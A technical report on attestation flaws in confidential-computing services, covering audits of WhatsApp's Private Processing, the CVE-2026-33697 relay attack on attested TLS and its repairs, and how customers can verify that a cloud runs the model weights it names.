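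The sandbox stopped the attack, and legitimate AML programs still worked because they only needed unencrypted memory. Each memory access by an AML program took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but this hardly slows the VM as a whole because these programs run mostly at start-up and access memory only a few times. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), a proposed Linux kernel change, applies the same rule.

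In Intel's TDX, by contrast, a VM's firmware records the tables, among other items, in a separate measurement register, according to a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference. A verifier that knows the register's expected value can detect a changed table.

### A version number that the attacker could write

A verifier can read the TCB version from the attestation report, which the secure processor's firmware writes, or from the VCEK certificate, which AMD signs. WhatsApp checked only the version in the report against the minimum it required.

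Suppose WhatsApp requires version 4 of the bootloader, and an attacker has a chip with version 1, which has a flaw that lets them run their own firmware. That firmware can write a 4 in the report, but it can't calculate the VCEK for version 4, so it signs with the version 1 key and presents AMD's certificate for that key.

| Check | What the phone finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The report shows at least version 4 | Version 4 | Pass |
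| The signature matches the certificate | Both belong to the key for version 1 | Pass |
| The report and the certificate show the same version | Version 4 and version 1 | Fail |

WhatsApp did not make the last of these checks. AMD designed the versioned key to expose this kind of attacker, but it was useless without that comparison. WhatsApp now compares the version numbers of the bootloader, the secure processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode.

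The new check does not stop an attacker who has extracted the root seed from a Milan chip. Hess and colleagues recommended accepting only Genoa or later processors.

### Reports that an attacker could use again

When the review began, the 64 bytes in the attestation report contained only the hash of the VM's public key. A phone could verify that the key belonged to a VM with an approved measurement, but not when the VM had requested the report, so one report could be used for any number of connections.

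An attacker who copied the matching private key once could therefore impersonate the VM from then on. Hess and colleagues describe an attack by employees who control part of Meta's network but can't get into the servers. They buy an AMD server, start the genuine WhatsApp image on it and steal the key by tampering with the memory. They then put an ordinary computer between Meta's gateway and the real service. It presents the old report, decrypts each user's messages, records them and passes them on. The user notices nothing because the summary arrives as normal.

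Physical attacks are often unreliable and may attract attention, and some side-channel attacks require millions of signatures. Without a freshness check, the attacker needs to succeed only once and can do so in private.

Meta fixed this by including a random value from the phone in every report. The phone rejects a report with any other value. According to the October 2026 white paper, the VM also generates a new key pair for each request. A key stolen in the way TEE.fail showed would previously have exposed every later user, but now it should be useful only for the connection the VM created it for.

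The client's random value shows that a report is new, but an attacker may still be able to relay a new report from another machine. CVE-2026-33697, a later flaw in the same type of connection, allowed this. Trail of Bits recommends that the report include a value derived from the messages that set up the connection, not just the random value.

### The wrong chip, log or GPU

WhatsApp also accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip. Hess and colleagues point out that VCEKs from compromised chips are freely available online and that AMD still issues certificates for those chips. An employee could download such a key and sign a report with an approved measurement. A random value from the phone does not prevent this, because the employee can sign a new report for every connection.

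Meta has only partly fixed the problem. It records each server's chip when the server joins the service, and publishes a hash of the chip's certificate in the Cloudflare log. Researchers can check whether a known stolen key appears there. They can't tell whether a listed chip is really in Meta's data centre or whether someone tampered with it before it joined. Meta considers the log sufficient for now and plans to add cryptographic proof of each server's identity.

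Hess and colleagues suggested going further by having Meta give each approved server a certificate and keep its private key only in the server's memory. Opening the case would cut the power and erase the key, and Meta would have to investigate before the server could rejoin.

Phones did not check which of Cloudflare's logs contained a measurement. Meta also had test logs that nobody monitored. An employee could have registered a malicious image in one of them, and phones would have accepted it. Phones now accept only logs on a fixed list.

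The log signatures also never expired, so an employee could have kept using an old image after researchers published a security hole in it. After the fix, the signature on a VM image lasts three weeks. Meta can withdraw an image sooner through a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Expiry dates only work if the VMs that check them have the correct time. To prevent the host from setting a VM's clock back, Meta combines an authenticated time server with a processor counter that the hypervisor cannot change.

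The VMs that run the models turned on Nvidia's confidential mode but did not check the GPU's attestation report. The host could have attached a device that posed as an Nvidia GPU, recorded the text and passed it to a real GPU with confidential mode off. Each VM now verifies the GPU during start-up and shuts down if the check fails.

Some models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, a connection that the H100 generation does not encrypt. To protect this data, Meta relies partly on the link's speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. That is a weak defence, given how quickly memory interposers became cheap.

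### An image that nobody could rebuild

The public log is useful only if researchers can find a backdoor in a logged image. Meta built its VM images from open-source and internal programs, some precompiled. One developer compiled the VM's UEFI firmware by hand and stored it where other employees could replace it.

Hess and colleagues describe how an employee could have exploited this. The firmware compares the kernel and the initial file system with expected 32-byte hashes. In their scenario, the employee changes the firmware to compare only the first four bytes of each hash, and slips this version into a routine update. Meta approves the update, and the new measurement enters the log.

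The employee then prepares a malicious file system whose hash begins with the right four bytes. This takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) tries, which an ordinary computer can manage, whereas matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries, which is impossible in practice. The malicious file system gives the employee full control of the VM, and the measurement still matches the log. The altered firmware behaves normally in tests, so a reviewer would have to notice a tiny change in the compiled code.

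Meta now builds its images automatically and records the source or the hash of every component, which makes it harder for one employee to replace a file. As of August 2025, however, outsiders still could not rebuild a complete image, so they could not confirm that the published source code produced the image on the servers.

Delayed publication weakens the log further. If an image contains an embargoed security fix, Meta may withhold it from researchers for up to 90 days, or sometimes longer. VM images expire within weeks, so Meta could replace an image before any outside researcher has seen it.

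Model weights and system prompts are not public at all. The log contains their hashes, and only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can examine the files. Hess and colleagues found a flaw in how Meta calculated these hashes. For a folder with two files, the rule was

folder hash = SHA-256( SHA-256(contents₁) ‖ SHA-256(contents₂) )

with the files in alphabetical order by name. The names themselves did not enter the calculation, so two different folders could have the same hash.

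| Contents | File name in the reviewed folder | File name in the altered folder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for long conversations | summarize_long | ignored |
| Prompt for short conversations | summarize_short | summarize_long |

In the altered folder, the service uses the short prompt for long conversations. An attacker could similarly add an apparently unused file to the model weights and later rename the files so that the VM loads it as the model. The log is therefore weaker evidence of which model is running. Meta replied that the private files contain no code and that its internal controls make the attack less feasible. The review's detailed results list this finding as unresolved, although its summary counts it as fixed.

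### NCC Group's parallel review

Meta also hired NCC Group, which spent 115 person-days on the system. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one low-risk finding open because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four.

Two of the most serious problems overlapped with Trail of Bits' findings. The log signatures on VM images did not expire, and phones got the encryption keys for the relay from Meta. Meta could have given one user a unique key, recognised that user's requests by it and sent them to a compromised server. Phones now get these keys from Fastly.

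The other major finding was also a gap in the measurement. The host could attach network interfaces to a VM, and the VM would activate them, so private data could leave through them. The VM's image would have been the same with or without the extra interfaces. Meta has since removed network interfaces from the image and passes all traffic through a few controlled channels.

The two companies judged hardware attacks differently. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered them infeasible as long as the log included the identity of each chip, because an attacker would need physical access, special tools and expertise. Hess and colleagues warned that the log did not fully establish where the chips came from or whether anyone had tampered with them.

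The cheap interposers used in TEE.fail and DDRop support the more cautious view, since Meta's own staff have physical access to the servers.

### Findings that stayed open

By August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 of Trail of Bits' 28 findings, partly resolved four and left eight open. Trail of Bits wrote in April 2026 that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This overstates the fixes, because the review lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. One is that attestation reports are only weakly tied to Meta's own chips, and the other is that outsiders can't rebuild the images.

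Another partly resolved finding concerns the VM's policy. WhatsApp already rejected VMs that permitted debug mode, but it did not require ciphertext hiding or a limit on power readings. It also ignored the field that shows whether the server has completed AMD's check for memory aliases, the defence against BadRAM. Meta replied that its version of the Linux hypervisor did not support the remaining policy settings, but it switched off simultaneous multithreading on its servers. This also protects them from StackWarp, an attack that became public five months later.

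None of the eight open findings rated higher than low severity. Besides the flaw in the folder hashes, they included these:

- **Tokenizer:** Its memory accesses could reveal the user's text to the host, the weakness that TDXRay later exploited on Intel's TDX. Hess and colleagues did not test this, but they suggested running the tokenizer on the phone.
- **Length of answers:** Encryption does not hide how long an answer is. Someone at Meta could train a model to give unusually long answers to messages with certain keywords, then watch the network for them.
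- **Recorded traffic:** An attacker could store encrypted connections and decrypt them years later with a quantum computer.
- **Cloudflare's log:** Entries were not linked to one another, so Cloudflare and Meta together could show different histories to different people.

For the log, Hess and colleagues suggested a chain of hashes. If Tₙ is the new entry and Dₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, the next hash is

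Dₙ = SHA-256( Dₙ₋₁ ‖ Tₙ )

Changing an old entry would change every later hash, so two people with the same latest hash would know they had seen the same history. In October 2026, Meta still described the log as a simple one maintained by a third party.

The tokenizer finding is the hardest to justify leaving open. Hess and colleagues rated it informational before TDXRay appeared, and Meta replied only that it would follow the research and keep hardening its systems.

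### Configuration errors that leave every signature valid

The reviews suggest errors to look for in any service that relies on SEV-SNP. With each of these errors, AMD's signature is genuine and the certificate chain is intact.

| Error | What an attacker can do | What prevents it | WhatsApp in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts a VM that permits debug mode | Have the secure processor decrypt the VM's memory | Reject any report whose policy permits debug mode | Already checked |
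| The verifier sets no minimum version, or trusts the number in the report | Use firmware with known flaws | Set a minimum for each component and compare the report with AMD's certificate | Fixed |
| The VM loads unmeasured files or tables | Run malicious code after the measurement | Measure every input or restrict what it can do | Fixed for the inputs that the reviewers found |
| The report contains no random value from the client | Reuse an old report with a stolen key | Require a new random value for each connection | Fixed |
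| Outsiders can't reproduce the measurement | Hide a backdoor in an approved image | Publish the source code and a build process that gives the same hash | Partly fixed |

A phone can rule out debug mode, outdated firmware and replayed reports by itself, using the attestation report and AMD's certificate. It has to rely on people who examine the software to find an unmeasured file or a backdoor in an approved image.

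Trail of Bits believes negative testing would have revealed many of these errors. A negative test checks that a faulty system fails, while developers usually test whether a correct one works. For example, a tester could present a report with an old random value or change one file on the host's disk, and the phone should refuse to connect. When Hess and colleagues altered one of the private files, the VM detected the mismatch and printed an error but started the service anyway.

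## CVE-2026-33697: a genuine report relayed from another machine

A valid attestation report proves that a VM with the right software is running on genuine hardware somewhere. Before sending a private prompt, a user also needs to know that their encrypted connection ends inside that VM. If it ends at an attacker's computer instead, the attacker can fetch a report from the real VM, show it to the user and read the prompt, much as TEE.fail used a GPU report borrowed from another machine. The random value that phones running WhatsApp now send doesn't prevent this, because the relayed report is freshly generated.

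In January 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM and Jean-Marie Jacquet of the University of Namur reported that all current implementations of one design were open to such relays. *TLS and TEEs*, a post by the vendor Cocos AI, lists four of them: the company's own platform (CoCoS), Meta's Private Processing, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The flaw in CoCoS became CVE-2026-33697 in March.

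### Two kinds of secret in one handshake

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection opens with an exchange of messages called the handshake. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client checks the server's software as part of connecting.

In the handshake, the two ends first agree on a shared secret by a method called Diffie–Hellman. Suppose both know the numbers 5 and 23. The client picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

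19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both now have the secret 2 and derive their encryption keys from it. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who sees only the two exchanged numbers (here 8 and 19) cannot calculate the secret.

This exchange does not show who is at the other end, so the server sends a certificate with a public key and uses the matching private key to sign the messages exchanged so far. The server then sends a Finished message, which only someone with the shared secret can calculate. On the web, a certificate authority vouches for the public key, but in attested TLS the VM can generate the key pair itself and use the attestation report to authenticate the public key.

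The server's secret number, 15, belongs to a single connection. The private signing key, called the TLS key below, may serve many connections.

### How the relay works

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) describe relays involving a client, an attacker and a genuine VM. Suppose the report covers the client's random value and the VM's public key, and the attacker controls the network in front of the VM and has a copy of the VM's TLS key.

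1. The client sends its random value and its public number, 8. The attacker intercepts the message.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the VM. They pass on the client's random value but send a public number of their own, 21, which they calculated from the secret 13.
3. The VM answers with its public number, 19, its certificate and a new report.
4. The attacker sends the client 21 in place of 19 and forwards the VM's certificate and report unchanged.
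5. The VM's signature covers the wrong handshake, so the attacker signs the client's handshake with the stolen TLS key.
6. The client finds the signature, the random value, the public key and the measurement correct. It encrypts the prompt and sends it.
7. The attacker decrypts the prompt, sends it to the VM over the other connection and returns the VM's answer.

The client shares the secret 18 with the attacker, and the attacker shares the secret 7 with the VM. The client treats 18 as a secret it shares with the VM, but the client and the VM have no secret in common.

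The client concludes that the other end is the attested VM because the report covers this public key and the other end has just signed with the matching private key. That conclusion holds only if the VM alone has the private key, which the report does not establish. On AMD, the firmware copies the VM's 64 bytes into the report without interpreting them, so the report's signature cannot show how the VM generated the key or whether the key has leaked.

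If the report covers only the client's random value, it isn't tied to any key, so the attacker can present their own key with the VM's report instead of stealing one. Requiring an ordinary web certificate as well makes this harder, because the attacker needs one that the client accepts, but the service's own operator could easily get one.

According to the vulnerability entry *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an attacker can obtain the TLS key through physical access to the server, side channels or transient-execution attacks, which exploit operations that the processor starts and then discards. TEE.fail recovered such a key from a VM's memory traffic. The key may also exist outside the VM from the start if another system generates it and supplies it to the VM.

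Poor random numbers are another possible cause. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Software that relied on those values might generate a predictable key. A VM that the host copies or rolls back might generate the same key twice. Both are plausible, but the draft does not show that either has exposed a key in an attested TLS product.

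Relays differ from diversion attacks, in which the attacker steers the client to a machine other than the intended one. Sardar had studied diversion attacks in earlier work with other colleagues. The analysis of relays starts from a version of the protocol that already prevents diversion, and that protection does not stop relays.

### Seven ways to tie the report to the connection

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) groups attested TLS designs by whether the VM has its report signed before, during or after the handshake. CoCoS and the other affected systems did it during the handshake. The paper calls this intra-handshake attestation and models seven versions of it, which differ in what the VM puts into the report.

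They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within a model. The attacker in such a model can read, block, change and invent messages, but cannot forge a signature without the key. Sardar and colleagues also let the attacker obtain the VM's TLS key. They tested this property for every report e:

if the client accepts e with secret a, and the VM issued e with secret b, then a = b

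In the example, a is 18 and b is 7, so the property fails. The researchers tested it for three secrets that TLS produces one after another:

- the shared Diffie–Hellman secret;
- the handshake key, which depends on that secret and on both sides' opening messages;
- the application key, which encrypts the prompt and depends on every message up to the server's Finished.

Sardar and colleagues report these results:

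| What the report contains | Used by | Same shared secret | Same handshake key | Same application key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random value from the client's TLS opening message | Meta, according to its earlier specification | No | No | No |
| Separate random value for attestation | None named | No | No | No |
| Early exporter | None named | Yes | No | No |
| VM's public key | None named | No | No | No |
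| Attestation value and early exporter | None named | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation value and public key | CoCoS 0.8.2, Contrast, the consortium's proof of concept, Meta's updated specification | No | No | No |
| Attestation value, public key and early exporter | An earlier draft standard | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' proposed repair | None named | Yes | Yes | No |

The early exporter is a value that TLS derives from the client's opening message, which includes the client's public number, 8. To get a matching report, the attacker would have to pass that message to the VM unchanged. The VM would then encrypt its reply, including the report, under the secret 2, which the attacker cannot calculate, so the relay described above would fail.

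Sardar and colleagues still classify all seven versions as vulnerable, because none of them ties the report to the application key. This is weaker evidence against the versions with the early exporter than against the others. A failed property shows that the client and the VM can hold different keys for the same report, but it doesn't by itself show that the attacker can read the prompt.

The application key depends on all the server's handshake messages, including the one that carries the attestation report. To bind the report to that key, the VM would have to finish the report before it could calculate the value that goes in it. The researchers therefore conclude that attestation during the handshake may never be able to bind to the application key on its own.

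Sardar and colleagues' model covers connections in which only the server authenticates itself, and it leaves out handshakes that start from a key both sides already share. It lets the attacker exploit weak hash functions and faulty Diffie–Hellman values, but they state that none of the published vulnerabilities depends on these weaknesses.

### Affected systems and severity scores

CoCoS lets several parties compute on their combined data inside confidential VMs. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both SEV-SNP and TDX. The vendor redesigned the attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the flaw remained.

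The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025 and informed the IETF, the internet standards body, on 11 January 2026. When the CVE appeared in late March, no patch was available. The entry recommended three measures to reduce, but not eliminate, the risk: up-to-date firmware, strict checks of every field in the report, and certificates from an authority for both client and server.

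Cocos AI rated the flaw at 7.8 out of 10. *CVE-2026-33697* lists a score of 7.5 and a second assessment of 6.3. In both of the CVE's assessments, the attack is complex and requires some local access, but the damage is assumed to spread beyond the vulnerable component only in the higher one.

Meta's case is less clear. Sardar and colleagues first classed Private Processing as a system whose reports cover only the client's random value, which would let an attacker relay a report without stealing a key. They based this on Meta's white paper and changed it after Meta updated the specification. But Trail of Bits, reviewing the WhatsApp system in early 2025, found that the report already contained a hash of the VM's public key. So the original classification may reflect an incomplete white paper rather than the running system. Either way, the review did not catch the relay, as Sardar (2026) pointed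 out in a talk.

Developers have published further advisories about attestation during the handshake since then:

| Developer | Date in 2026 | Advisories and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Edgeless Systems | 29 July | One at 7.4 |
| Cocos AI | 16 August | Two at 9.1 |
| Edgeless Systems | 24 August | One between 9.0 and 10.0 |
| Privasys | 3 and 6 September | Six at 7.4 and one at 6.3 |

Sardar and colleagues list 14 published entries, but these cover fewer than 14 distinct flaws. Three are the original CoCoS flaw under different identifiers. Some of the Privasys advisories probably describe the same weakness in different packages, since the company had acknowledged in July that the CVE applied to two of them. The researchers expected another 26 entries, with provisional scores.

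They also compare the CVE's score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks such as BadRAM and Fabricked, and conclude that attested TLS is "currently one of the weakest links in the ecosystem". The scores are weak evidence for this. TEE.fail and WireTap have no scores because Intel and AMD treated them as out of scope. The researchers list the two BreakFAST flaws at 4.2 and 5.9, but AMD rated one of them much higher. An attacker may also first need a hardware attack such as TEE.fail to steal the TLS key.

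### A fault in the protocol, not in the signature

A defender of attestation can reply that the flaw lies in one protocol design, not in attestation itself. The model supports this, because it shows the relay succeeding even with sound hardware, a genuine VM and a report that nobody can forge. Whether the relay succeeds depends on what the report covers and when the VM produces it.

This distinction does little to protect users of an affected service, however. The client cannot detect the relay by requiring a newer TCB version or a different measurement, because every field in the report correctly describes the genuine VM. AMD and Intel also leave it to software developers to link the report to the connection, and all four groups got it wrong.

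A stronger objection is that anyone who holds the VM's private key can already impersonate the VM. In ordinary TLS, someone who steals a server's key can impersonate the server, and nobody calls that a flaw in TLS. On this view, the attack succeeds in the model only because the model assumes the attacker has the key.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps to test this objection by examining what an attacker must steal to defeat various designs. If the report covers the same long-lived key that identifies the service, the attacker needs only that key and an ordinary computer, provided they can still get matching reports. Attestation then adds no second barrier against someone who has stolen the key. If the report instead covers a secret that belongs to the current connection, the attacker needs that secret as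 well.

Contrary to the objection, stealing the key is also not the same as controlling the VM. An attacker who copied the key once, through a side channel that the operator later closed, could still use the relay to read the prompts of everyone who connects until the VM changes its key. Without the relay, the stolen key would not let the attacker decrypt other users' connections to the VM, because each connection has its own Diffie–Hellman secret.

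The objection is more convincing when the key is short-lived. Because Private Processing now creates a new key pair for each request, an attacker would have to extract the key while the phone waited for an answer, whereas TEE.fail took minutes. An attacker who could read secrets from the VM that quickly could probably take the prompt directly. A predictable key would be an exception, because the attacker could calculate it in advance. Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta and Contrast as vulnerable in September. That is correct within their model, but the practical risk for Meta appears much smaller than for a service that keeps the same key.

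### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues prefer a fix that completes the handshake before the VM produces the report. The client and the VM each calculate a value from the completed connection, and the VM includes its value in the report. In a relay attack, the client's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the VM produce different values, so the client rejects the report. The researchers believe this can tie the report to the application key. The client must not send the prompt until it has checked the report.

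When attestation happens after the handshake, a service can repeat it during a long connection. Attestation during the handshake does not allow this, so a client that wants regular reports needs the later procedure anyway. Sardar and colleagues argue that attestation during the handshake only adds complexity.

Several developers have changed their approach. The consortium archived its proof of concept on 22 July, and Privasys moved two packages to attestation after the handshake on 4 September. CoCoS 0.9.0 sends its evidence separately over the TLS connection, according to Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. The post calls this level 2 binding, which in the researchers' terms means that the evidence is bound to the handshake key but not to the application key.

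### TLSLatch and binding to the current session

Another repair is to put the current connection's secrets or public numbers into the report. TLS+RA, a 2025 design that Sardar co-authored, uses the shared Diffie–Hellman secret together with the handshake messages. The service has to modify its TLS library to do this.

TLSLatch, which Gu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, leaves the application, its certificate and its TLS library unchanged. A program inside the VM watches for the public number that the VM sends in each handshake and requests a report containing

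b = H( server role, group, Y )

where H is a hash function, Y is the VM's public number and the group specifies the arithmetic, such as the 5 and 23 in the example. On the client's device, another program holds back outgoing data until it has checked the report against the number that the client received.

In the example, the report covers 19, but the client received 21 from the attacker, so the check fails. If the attacker forwards 19 instead, the client calculates the secret, 2. Even with a stolen TLS key, the attacker can't calculate that secret without knowing 6 or 15, and so can't produce the Finished message or decrypt the prompt.

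Sardar and colleagues argue that a report must cover a shared secret to prevent relays, but TLSLatch uses only a public number. Their test is whether the client and the VM agree on the same key, whereas Gu and colleagues test whether the attacker can read the request. Gu and colleagues wrote their proof by hand and did not check it in ProVerif. It assumes that the VM generated Y itself and keeps the matching secret inside, which requires the VM's kernel, TLS library and watching program to work correctly.

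Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a confidential VM from Hygon, a Chinese processor maker, with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. TLSLatch added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to a 1 KB request. A 64 MB transfer took at most 4.6% longer than with ordinary TLS, because the client program takes no part in the connection after the check. Signing a report took about 3.4 milliseconds, which limited the server to roughly 270 requests a second, compared with 290 for TLS+RA and about 3,000 for ordinary TLS.

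A faster mode checks many connections with one report and reached 94% of the speed of ordinary TLS. But on average, it confirmed the oldest connections more than four seconds after they opened. A user who sent a private prompt would find out about a relay only after the attacker had read the prompt.

| Repair | What the report covers | What has to change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation after the handshake | A value from the completed connection | Client and server software | The client has to wait for a further exchange |
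| TLS+RA | The shared secret and the handshake messages | The TLS library | Harder to add to existing services |
| TLSLatch | The VM's public number for this connection | An added program at each end | No resumed connections or early data |

TLSLatch also requires the client's TLS connection to end inside the VM. Many services decrypt traffic at a gateway first, so they would need a second encrypted layer for the prompt. None of these repairs shows where the VM is, so the client still has to check the server's identity.

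### The SEAT working group

The IETF's working group for this problem is SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). Thomas Fossati's draft for attestation during the handshake, which combines all three values in the table of results, predates SEAT's current proposals. Its authors withdrew it on 23 July 2026.

In September, SEAT was considering at least three proposals, all still drafts by individual authors. One, expat, attests only after the handshake. The other two, early-attestation and FACTS, attest during the handshake and can do so again afterwards. Sardar and colleagues report, based on analysis with ProVerif, that both of these are vulnerable to the same relay. They concede that the later attestation in early-attestation may prevent it. If so, a client would be safe, but only if it waited for the later report before sending the prompt.

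Sardar co-authored a competing design and so is not a neutral judge. However, the ProVerif models are public, and several participants in the IETF's discussions have reproduced the results, some with their own models. Participants have also asked what security property a combined design provides that attestation after the handshake does not, and Sardar and colleagues know of none.

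## Checking that a cloud runs the model it names

Suppose a customer rents a language model with 8 billion parameters from a cloud company. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. The company runs it in a confidential VM on an Intel processor with TDX, connected to an Nvidia H100 GPU. The customer pays for full precision, meaning the 16-bit weights the developer published, and wants proof that the answers come from exactly those weights.

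The company could save money by running something cheaper. The model's weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits each, but only about 4 GB if they are quantized (rounded) to 4 bits. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of this size, Llama-3.1-8B, in both forms. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 16-bit version got 58.9% of the answers right and the 4-bit version 51.4%, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The company could also send some requests to a smaller model. A customer is unlikely to notice either change from a single answer.

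A TDX quote has no field for a model's name, so the customer has to connect the published weights to the answers through five links.

| Link | Evidence | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to image | A build that anyone can repeat with the same result | Add hidden code to a program whose source looks harmless |
| Image to measurement | A quote with the hash expected for the image | Run a different image |
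| Loading program to weights | A hash of the weights that the measurement covers | Load other weights without changing the measurement |
| Weights to GPU | The GPU's own report, and a measured program that checks it | Use an unprotected GPU or a device that imitates one |
| Answer to connection | An encrypted connection that ends inside the attested VM | Show the quote, but answer from another machine |

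### What the measurement has to cover

The inference server is the program that loads the weights and generates the answers. A customer can read its source code, but the company runs a compiled image. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI laboratory Anthropic, divides the build into compiling the program, putting it in a container and packaging the container as a VM image. All three steps have to give the same bytes every time for the customer to check the image by rebuilding it from source. Otherwise, the customer can use tools that compare the compiled program with its source, or rely on a third party that has done so.

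The customer then compares the hash of the image with the measurement in the quote. This comparison is useful only if the image contains the inference server, and it may not. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem in the company's own cloud platform. The VM's launch measurement covers the software that manages containers, but the containers start later. Two customers' programs on the same type of VM therefore have the same attestation.

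Confidential AI encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate confidential VM, which releases it only to a particular container image started with particular arguments. The right image started with different arguments receives the encrypted weights but not the key.

Even a full measurement of an inference server does not show which model it runs, because the same server can run many models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this design so that the server image contains no secrets and rarely has to change. The server usually loads the weights from a disk after the measurement is complete.

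The same applies to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and to the sampling settings, which control how the server chooses each word from the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the server answers "yes" 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares both probabilities and rescales them:

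0.6² / ( 0.6² + 0.4² ) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69

The customer now gets "yes" 69% of the time from the same weights and the same measured program. To rule this out, the measurement also has to cover the settings and system prompt, or the customer has to send them with each request and check that the measured code cannot override them.

### Binding the weights to the measurement

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in confidential VMs, puts a hash of the weights into the measurement before the VM has loaded them. It works like this:

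1. Tinfoil takes a fixed version of the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and packs it into a read-only disk image.
2. A standard Linux tool hashes every block of the image, then hashes those hashes in groups until only one value, the root hash, is left.
3. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the command line of the VM's kernel, which the measurement covers.
4. Whenever the inference server reads a block, the kernel checks the block against the root hash.

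With four blocks whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and two hashes in each group, the calculation is

root = H( H( h₁ ‖ h₂ ) ‖ H( h₃ ‖ h₄ ) )

A change to the third block changes h₃ and therefore the root. To check that block, the kernel needs only h₄ and the combined hash of the first two blocks, so it doesn't have to read the whole model. The 16 GB of weights in the example make about 4 million blocks of 4 KB. If each group contains 128 hashes, four levels are enough.

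The customer can download the same version from Hugging Face, repeat the packing and compare the root hash. This works only if the packing tool gives the same result each time.

The root hash identifies the file on the disk, but it does not show whether the model runs at full precision, because some inference servers can round the weights while loading them. A company could therefore store the correct 16-bit file, pass every check and still run the model at 8 bits. The measurement also has to cover the setting that controls rounding, and the customer has to check that setting.

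A company that openly serves a quantized model can prove how it made the model. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, a confidential VM receives the full model, quantizes it and publishes an attestation linking the hash of the original to the hash of the result. A customer who accepts a 4-bit model can then confirm that it came from the right original. *PAL∗M* (2026) extends the idea to fine-tuning and chat sessions without revealing confidential models or training data, and has a prototype on TDX and the H100.

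### From the weights to the answer

The GPU's report does not identify the model that the GPU is running, so the customer relies on the measured inference server to send the GPU the checked weights.

The GPU's driver also has to be part of the VM's measurement. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of confidential VMs on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, found that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the encryption between the VM and the GPU.

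Finally, the customer's connection has to end inside the VM and be protected against relays. Google Cloud offers software for this that sets up attested TLS between a customer's application and the inference server. In a design by Schnabl and colleagues, the VM also produces an attestation for every answer, covering the hash of the weights, the prompt and the answer. The customer could later show this attestation to a regulator, whereas an ordinary attested connection is convincing only to the person who made it.

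The whole chain fails if the signed evidence is false, as in the TEE.fail attack on Intel servers and the Fabricked attack on AMD servers. Even when the evidence is true, the protection does not cover several dangers listed in Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, including a malicious VM image from the model's provider and an application that logs what users send.

### What a tenant could reproduce on Google Cloud

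CENSUS tried to build much of this chain as an ordinary tenant. In April 2025, it tested early-access machines with TDX and H100 GPUs. It prepared its own Ubuntu image, calculated the expected measurements and compared them with the quote.

| Measurement in the quote | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Intel's TDX module | Nobody outside Intel could rebuild the module and check the hash |
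| MRTD | The VM's UEFI firmware | Matched with Google's own tool, but Google did not publish the source code |
| RTMR0 | Configuration that the firmware records during start-up | CENSUS did not calculate an expected value because this register varies more |
| RTMR1 | The kernel image | Exact match |
| RTMR2 | Later stages of start-up | Zero, as expected for this image |

CENSUS packed the kernel, the initial file system and the command line into one file, and the measurement of that file matched exactly. If the command line includes a root hash of the weights, as Tinfoil's does, that hash should therefore be part of a measurement that a customer can reproduce.

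The gaps are in the layers below, the TDX module and the firmware. The module keeps the hypervisor out of the VM, and the firmware starts the kernel, so a backdoor in either could defeat the checks on the weights. The customer has to trust Intel for the module and Google for the firmware. The quote has a field for the module's signer, but it was empty, which Intel said was normal for a module it had signed itself. Intel can make its code easier to verify than this, because CENSUS rebuilt the program that signs Intel's quotes and got the same hash as Intel's version.

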